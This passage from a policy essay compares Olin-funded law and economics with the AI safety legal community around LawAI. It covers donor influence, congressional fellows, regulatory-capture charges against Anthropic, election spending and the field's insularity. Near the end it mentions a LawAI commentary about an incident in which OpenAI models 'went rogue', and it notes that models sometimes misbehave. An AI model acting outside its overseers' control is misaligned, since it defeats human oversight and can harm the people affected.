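The problem may grow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings, mainly Anthropic's and OpenAI's, would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's employees plan to give away billions. If much of that money goes to AI safety groups, those groups will depend on people who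 became rich from a company the groups want to restrain.

### Speaking for people who cannot object

People born in 2150 cannot fire their advocates, as a client can fire a lawyer, or leave, as members can leave an organization that misrepresents them. They also cannot deny what an advocate says they want, so the advocate can attribute almost any preference to them, including the advocate's own. The Legal Priorities Project's own members worried about this.

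Courts deal with a similar problem when a case involves a small child. They can appoint a guardian to speak for the child, but a judge supervises the guardian and can replace them if they do the job badly. Nobody appointed the AI safety lawyers, and no judge supervises them.

Donor-funded advocates cannot bind future people on their own, because a legislature has to pass any bill they support and a later one can repeal it. Future people cannot dismiss these advocates, but they also cannot dismiss the executives who decide how fast to build AI, or the legislators who leave those decisions to the executives. Silencing the advocates would therefore not give future people any control.

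This reply is most convincing when advocates ask for something reversible, such as safety reports or outside audits. It is weaker when they claim that the interests of trillions of unborn people should outweigh what living voters want. The size of that group makes the claim sound stronger, but it doesn't help advocates know what those people would want.

### Fellows in government offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writes that three senators leading work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had another, who had come directly from OpenAI. Lazzaro says a 1970 law on exchanging government personnel allows nonprofits to pay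 such salaries.

Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward distant dangers and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". The fellows worked on policy, and most were not lawyers developing legal doctrine, but their funder also supported LawAI.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship, says that it takes no policy positions, that it does not select fellows by ideology, and that host offices decide what the fellows work on. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. It also reports $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

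Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Calling them industry staffers goes too far, because their employer is a nonprofit. But the concern about a conflict was reasonable, because the nonprofit's largest known donor held shares in Anthropic in 2023.

The article's main example is a bill that Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025, after hosting a fellow. It would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, which could cost Nvidia sales while helping American AI developers, including Anthropic. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so the example shows only an opportunity to influence it.

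Members of Congress can end a fellowship or ignore the fellow's advice, which gives them more control than a state has over a foundation's conditional grant. Voters have less control because they would first have to know the fellow was there. A congressional office could fix much of this problem by publicly listing each outside-funded fellow, the funder and the subjects the fellow works on.

### Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

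Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

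Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the accusation "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A week after the accusation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that he agreed with Vice President Vance about AI's benefits (Amodei 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*).

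Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, summarizes it as the claim that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily meet. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the largest developers and favor smaller ones, and that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or less capable models.

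Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so it would pay less than 0.02 percent of its revenue. A startup with $50 million in revenue would pay 20 percent and might close. If the law exempts companies below $500 million, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties, the startup pays nothing. But a competitor with $600 million in revenue still pays about 1.7 percent, more than a hundred times Anthropic's share. Amodei's argument is therefore a good answer for startups but a weaker one for mid-sized rivals.

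A rule can be good even if it gives Anthropic an advantage. Kahn points out that restaurant chains can probably meet food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. For his charge to be serious, Sacks would need to show that particular provisions do little for safety while keeping competitors out.

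More money went into the dispute over AI regulation during 2026. In July, Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections, that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, which also supports regulation, according to Earle (2026) in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accused organizations that warn about AI of depending on Anthropic's allies.

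Events in the fall are evidence against the view that the safety community is a front for Anthropic. In October, LawAI's Charlie Bullock criticized the company's draft bill. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful ones. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community."

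The draft bill also fits poorly with Sacks's theory, because a company seeking rules that only it could meet would be unlikely to propose unlicensed auditors. It fits better with an older worry that a large company will help write the rules that suit it best. None of LawAI's known grants came from Anthropic, but that is limited reassurance without a full list of donors.

### What the industry spends

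Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up what AI companies, executives and investors gave before the midterm elections to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. The center is itself an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on such spending. Its total almost certainly includes Anthropic's gifts.

| Who paid | For what | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
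| OpenAI, Anthropic and leading AI executives and investors | Groups active in the 2026 elections | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Earle |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Federal lobbying on all subjects, 2022 | Nearly $69 million | Lazzaro |
| Good Ventures | Horizon, 2023 | $11.8 million | Washington Examiner |
| LawAI | All its spending, 2024 and 2025 | About $7 million | LawAI |

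The election money alone is about 25 times what LawAI spent in two years. Companies have also paid for scholarship. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that Google had made payments of $5,000 to $400,000 over the previous decade to help finance hundreds of academic papers that were useful in its disputes with regulators.

These sums show that donors won't leave the industry unable to reply, but Reich could still object to both kinds of spending. One point in the donors' favor is that LawAI, as a charity, may not support candidates, and the law limits its lobbying. A point against them is that they can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, while donors to a super PAC can't.

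The money also cannot guarantee a result. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. A group linked to OpenAI attacked Bores, and he lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher.

### What the public wants

Americans broadly share the community's unease. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

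Public support for caution does not imply support for a computing threshold or a particular rule on damages. People may also dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life, which a law requiring safety reports would not address.

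Campaigns may also shape the public opinion that people want to judge them by. The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei's warnings for the public's hostility to AI. Amodei attributes it to a lack of trust and to the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it promised. Without a way to separate these causes, a poll can't show that the advocates are merely following public opinion.

Even clear majority support wouldn't answer the objection about unequal influence. If two bills would both be popular, a donor who pays for the drafting still has more say than other citizens over which one Congress considers. A lack of support wouldn't make the work illegitimate either. If it did, the NAACP should have stopped suing over segregated schools wherever most white voters liked them. Polls are most useful against the false charge that a small group is imposing a fear that almost nobody else shares.

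### Olin's programs and LawAI

Olin's programs were more open about their funding than LawAI is. Anyone who read the foundation's name on a program could guess at the donor's politics and interests. John Olin's interests included a company that made chemicals that federal agencies regulated. LawAI does not name its donors. It could publish the names of the largest and ask whether they hold shares in AI companies. Donors who value their privacy might leave, but LawAI would then know how much of its income depended on anonymity.

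Neither funder appears to have had a veto over scholars' conclusions. LawAI has put this in writing for its academic fellows, who lack tenure and so need the protection more than the Yale professors Olin funded.

Opponents could read and attack the scholarship that Olin funded, and critical legal scholars did so in the same law schools. Critics can do the same with LawAI's articles. It is harder for them to answer what is said in private, as in Manne's classes for judges, which Olin also helped fund through Manne's center, and LawAI's briefings for congressional staff. AI companies have lobbyists who can visit the same congressional offices to respond. LawAI could help everyone else respond by publishing the memos and draft bills it gives to legislators.

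Law and economics outlived the Olin Foundation because universities already paid the field's professors. LawAI also lost a major funder, the Future Fund, but survived by finding other donors. If its academic fellows get permanent jobs at law schools, those schools will pay them whether they continue the work or change their minds about it.

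## What the two communities tend to overlook

People who share a method or a forecast tend to miss the same things, even when no donor tells them what to conclude. Critics of law and economics say its members pay too little attention to who is poor and who has power. Critics of the AI safety legal community say its members neglect harms that AI already causes.

### Efficiency and the poor

Suppose an employer could spend $200 on a machine guard that would halve a worker's chance of losing a finger. A worker with savings would accept $500 less in wages to have the guard. A worker who is behind on the rent would give up only $50. If we measure the guard's value by willingness to pay, it is efficient for the worker with savings and wasteful for the other, although the injury would be the same.

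Economists who want judges to choose efficient rules usually say that helping the poor should be left to the tax system. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) make the best-known version of this argument in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. They accept that distribution matters but argue that legal rules are a poor way to change it.

For example, suppose a high earner's driving causes $1,000 a year in expected harm, and the law makes the driver pay for all of it. A device that would prevent the harm costs $1,500, so it isn't worth buying. Now the courts double the damages for people with high incomes, hoping to help poorer victims. The driver, who would otherwise expect to pay $2,000, buys the device and is $500 worse off. The victims gain nothing, because they were already fully compensated for the accidents the device prevents. If the legislature instead kept ordinary damages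 and taxed the driver an extra $400, the driver would be $100 better off than under doubled damages, and the government would have $400 to give to poor people.

Like the tax, the doubled damages discourage work, because the driver can avoid them by earning less. Unlike the tax, they also lead to wasteful precautions. In an earlier version, *The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax* (1993), Kaplow and Shavell wrote that replacing the inefficient legal rule and adjusting taxes could make every person better off.

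This proves that a better combination of law and taxes exists, but not that any legislature will enact it. If a judge picks the efficient rule and Congress doesn't change taxes, the worker who is behind on the rent gets neither the guard nor the money.

Other critics accept most of the model. Some economists agree that courts shouldn't set damages by a person's income, but find that rules should still favor the less well-off when people differ in how they respond to the law. Drivers may also underestimate their chance of causing an accident. If so, they would hardly think about doubled damages when deciding how much to work, but they would notice a tax in every paycheck.

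*Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules* lists older arguments for keeping redistribution out of legal rules, including that judges are not competent to do it. That is a good objection to redistribution by a judge who sees two parties and knows little about anyone else, but a weaker one when an agency is writing a safety rule for a whole industry. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is most useful to a legislature, which controls both the taxes and the rules.

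### Behavior and economic power

Early law and economics also relied on a simple picture of how people make decisions. Lawyers often took the Coase theorem to mean that free bargaining leads to the same arrangement whichever side the law favors. That requires people to value a thing about the same whether or not they own it. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, people who had just been given a coffee mug typically asked about twice as much to sell it as others would pay. If people feel the same way about a quiet street, they may refuse to sell a legal right to quiet that they would never have bought. A judge might then find that the efficient outcome depends on who has the right to begin with.

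*Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (Britton-Purdy and colleagues, 2020) makes a broader criticism of American legal thought, describing what it calls the "Twentieth-Century Synthesis." In its account, scholars of subjects such as contracts and antitrust came to ask mainly whether a rule was efficient, while scholars of constitutional law settled for formal equality, meaning that the law treats people alike on paper. Neither group had much reason to study an employer's power over workers with few other options. The paper calls for legal scholars to give power, equality and democracy the place that efficiency and neutrality have now.

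Their point about neutrality is a serious problem for judges who rely on efficiency. Prices depend on who owns what and on the rules courts and legislatures wrote about contracts, unions and debt. A judge who uses today's prices to decide what is efficient therefore builds on earlier legal decisions, some of which may have been unfair. The worker behind on the rent might offer more for the machine guard if the law had made it easier to join a union.

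The framework is less useful for deciding individual cases. A judge who agrees that employers have too much power still has to decide how much this employer should have spent on the guard, and the Hand formula at least offers a method for doing that. Critical legal studies had a similar weakness, which limited its influence on courts.

### Whether money or method caused the gaps

The neglect of distribution comes mostly from the method. By the 1930s, economists were separating the size of a gain from who receives it, decades before the Olin Foundation paid for any law-school program. Kaplow and Shavell taught at Harvard, which had an Olin program, but their result follows from their assumptions, whoever paid for the work.

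Olin's money did not stop scholars from correcting the picture of human behavior either. In 1998 Christine Jolls of Harvard and two Chicago professors, Thaler and Cass Sunstein, published an influential article on a behavioral approach to law and economics. Both universities had Olin programs. But Manne's course for judges ended that year, so the judges had mostly learned the older picture.

Funding probably mattered more for what judges learned about economic power. Economists have long studied monopoly and the power of large employers to hold down wages. Manne's syllabus for judges covered monopoly but did not have to include the case for regulation. A donor who pays to teach judges only some parts of economics can leave them with a gap that economists don't have.

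### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

*Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The present harms that concern such critics include biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and lost jobs.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions most of them. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper acknowledges that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

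The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in style.

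The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. There was no drop in the third and largest experiment, where people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

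The paper's title overstates these mixed results, though they count against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or jobs. The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions, because a reader can rate both dangers as serious without choosing between them, while a senator with one AI adviser has to decide what that adviser works on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open questions.

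Advocates also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that public concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, while campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement.

LawAI's publication titles give some idea of what its lawyers work on. Of twenty titles listed from January to May 2026 and another twenty from August to November, none is about discrimination, copyright or lost jobs. One publication from April applies *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case on when therapists must protect people their patients threaten, to AI. Many of the others deal with liability, incident reports, audits, government use of AI or the conduct of AI agents. Some of these subjects matter now, and better liability rules could help victims of small accidents as well as large ones. But the lists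 leave out much of what worried the editors of *Nature*.

A gap in LawAI's work doesn't show that anyone else is doing less. Some LawAI researchers might otherwise have followed effective altruism's old advice to earn money and donate it, and joined corporate law firms rather than civil rights groups. To show that LawAI crowds out other work, critics would need examples of funders, legislators or lawyers who dropped work on present harms in favor of existential risk.

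One community could most easily gain at the other's expense through a legislative bargain. If a federal bill on the most advanced models also overrode state rules on biased hiring software, AI safety lawyers could get what they wanted while job applicants lost protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI has argued for overriding only narrow categories of state law, and only in exchange for substantive federal policy. That would reduce the danger if Congress kept the categories narrow.

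How people define AI safety also affects who gets help. A single suicide after conversations with a chatbot falls far below the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) prefer a simpler definition that counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. If the same test applied to lawyers, those who sued Character.AI over such a death would be AI safety lawyers.

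### How the AI safety field forms its beliefs

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how people in the wider AI safety field come to share beliefs. They looked at four kinds of activity: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In their example, a student joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. If this student later publishes a claim about AI, many of the people who check it will have followed the same path.

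*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which describes itself as an ethnography, warns mainly about the risk of a monoculture. Members of the field rely heavily on trust and reputation, so a mistaken idea from a respected person could spread without much checking.

Ahmed became interested in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was reaching people outside the community. She told Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that some computer science professors used his foundation's grants to take time off from teaching and didn't ask about the ideas behind the money. Some law professors may have viewed Olin's money much the same way.

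The study has important limits. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety researchers are more closed than, for example, AI ethics researchers. They also studied the field as a whole rather than its lawyers in particular. Even if the community is close-knit, its views could still be right.

The study's own review had a similar weakness. The study warns about the dangers of like-minded groups, but its reviewers were like-minded scholars. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors understandably wanted a supportive process, because earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of the computing community.

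Other evidence suggests more disagreement than the word "monoculture" implies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews, found safety experts more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts each chose their three main concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Only 26.8 percent chose the most popular risk, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5 percent expected for each risk if the experts had chosen at random. However, the survey included experts from outside the AI safety community.

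### Where AI safety lawyers could go wrong together

The community risks recruiting from only a few networks. LawAI offers $5,000 to eligible people who refer a candidate it later hires. Referrals are a cheap way to find good lawyers, but people tend to know others like themselves. LawAI has thousands of fellowship applicants a year, so it could easily recruit from outside its circle.

A few people also write much of what LawAI publishes. Of the 85 LawAI publications on one list, Bullock wrote or co-wrote 18, and four colleagues wrote or co-wrote 11 to 15 each. This is normal for a small think tank, but outsiders who read ten of its papers may be hearing from the same few people.

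Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a similar problem among technical researchers. Many live in the Bay Area or London, share a small number of funders and publish on their own forums because journals are slow. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team, said choosing someone he already knew was "just so much easier". Lawyers who rely on these researchers may repeat their mistakes, and peer review is unlikely to catch them because students edit most American law journals.

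The lawyers also depend on AI companies for facts. Outsiders can test a released model, but only the company decides who can examine it before release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher at the company said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. Both sources are unnamed, but a company would have obvious reasons for such a policy. A lawyer who drafts a rule from published research may therefore be relying on selective evidence.

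Public agencies have limited means to fill the gap. According to LawAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly a twentieth of what Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher. LawAI advises companies, and some of its former fellows work at them. These contacts bring useful information, but they give LawAI's staff a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Litigators have an advantage in getting information because courts can order defendants to hand over documents.

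Lawyers who share a forecast could make larger errors as a group. LawAI's academic fellowship, for example, favors people whose research fits its forecast of vast social change. Suppose nine lawyers each have a 30 percent chance of misjudging whether a new kind of model is dangerous. If they judge independently, the majority view will be wrong about 10 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same forecast, they will all be wrong together 30 percent of the time, and their agreement will make the mistake harder to notice.

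Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher estimated a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as human extinction. People often quote this figure, but repeating it adds no evidence beyond the original survey.

Lawmakers have already written one shared assumption into law, that the amount of computing used to train a model shows how dangerous it is. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a 2024 article by Christoph Winter and Bullock published by LawAI, is about legal tests that stop serving their purpose. The community has therefore examined this kind of mistake, although computing thresholds remain one of its main tools.

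The last danger is a focus on American and European law, although LawAI also does some work on international rules. Its twenty titles from August to November 2026 include two on China, but no other country outside the United States and the EU appears in either of the 2026 lists. This focus is reasonable because American companies build many of the most advanced models and other countries may copy the EU's rules.

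People elsewhere will still live with the results. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that both the existential-risk debate and the focus on immediate harms neglect the global South. It cites misinformation in Kenya that predates today's chatbots. Copying a foreign law may not help much. The EU's rules, for example, depend on a regulator that can question OpenAI or Google, which many countries lack. The law and development movement made a similar mistake in its assumptions about foreign institutions.

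### Whether the risks are still speculative

When critics first called these dangers hypothetical, much of the legal work concerned systems that did not exist. As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. LawAI's September commentary *OpenAI Models Went Rogue* called for a better investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Another LawAI commentary, on SB 53, explained to companies' technical staff how to report the internal use of their models.

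The community's expectation of rapid progress has held up better than its critics' doubts, but that is not evidence for every prediction its members make. Human extinction is still a forecast, and nobody can measure its probability. AI systems that misbehave may or may not lead to systems that nobody can stop.

The charge of speculation therefore applies to some legal proposals more than others. Incident reports and outside audits are useful because models sometimes misbehave. But Gabriel Weil's formula for punitive damages needs an estimate of catastrophic risk, which it still lacks. A law that pauses development because of extinction risk would also depend on such an estimate, or at least on a view about how much uncertainty the public should accept.

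### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The history of law and economics suggests that funders should pay for critics and for other methods early. In antitrust, the main challenge to the Chicago school gained strength only forty years after *Sylvania*, and the Court's precedents remain. AI safety lawyers hope to prevent an irreversible disaster, so they have less time to learn from their critics.

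LawAI has taken some steps in this direction. It lets its academic fellows use rival methods and criticize its positions. In October 2025, it published an article by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on the limits of liability and insurance, two subjects covered by its own research program. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published an article on insularity that named Coefficient Giving as part of the problem.

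These examples show that a funder can tolerate criticism, but they don't show that the criticism led anyone to correct a mistake. The effective altruist prizes for criticism that Bliss described are also uncertain evidence, because Ahmed and colleagues list prize competitions among the practices that sustain the community. If insiders judge the entries, they may reward objections they already partly accept.

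*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose attempts to find flaws in their work, so that outsiders could check it. The proposal is sensible, but there is no good evidence yet that such a code reduces errors.

As a stronger safeguard, LawAI could try reserving some fellowships for lawyers who doubt its forecast and having outside professors choose those lawyers. It could ask all fellows to record what they expect their proposed rules to achieve, then after several years compare the doubters' and the other fellows' predictions with what happened. There may be nothing to compare for proposals about extinction, but many of LawAI's lawyers also make testable claims about audits, reporting and insurance.
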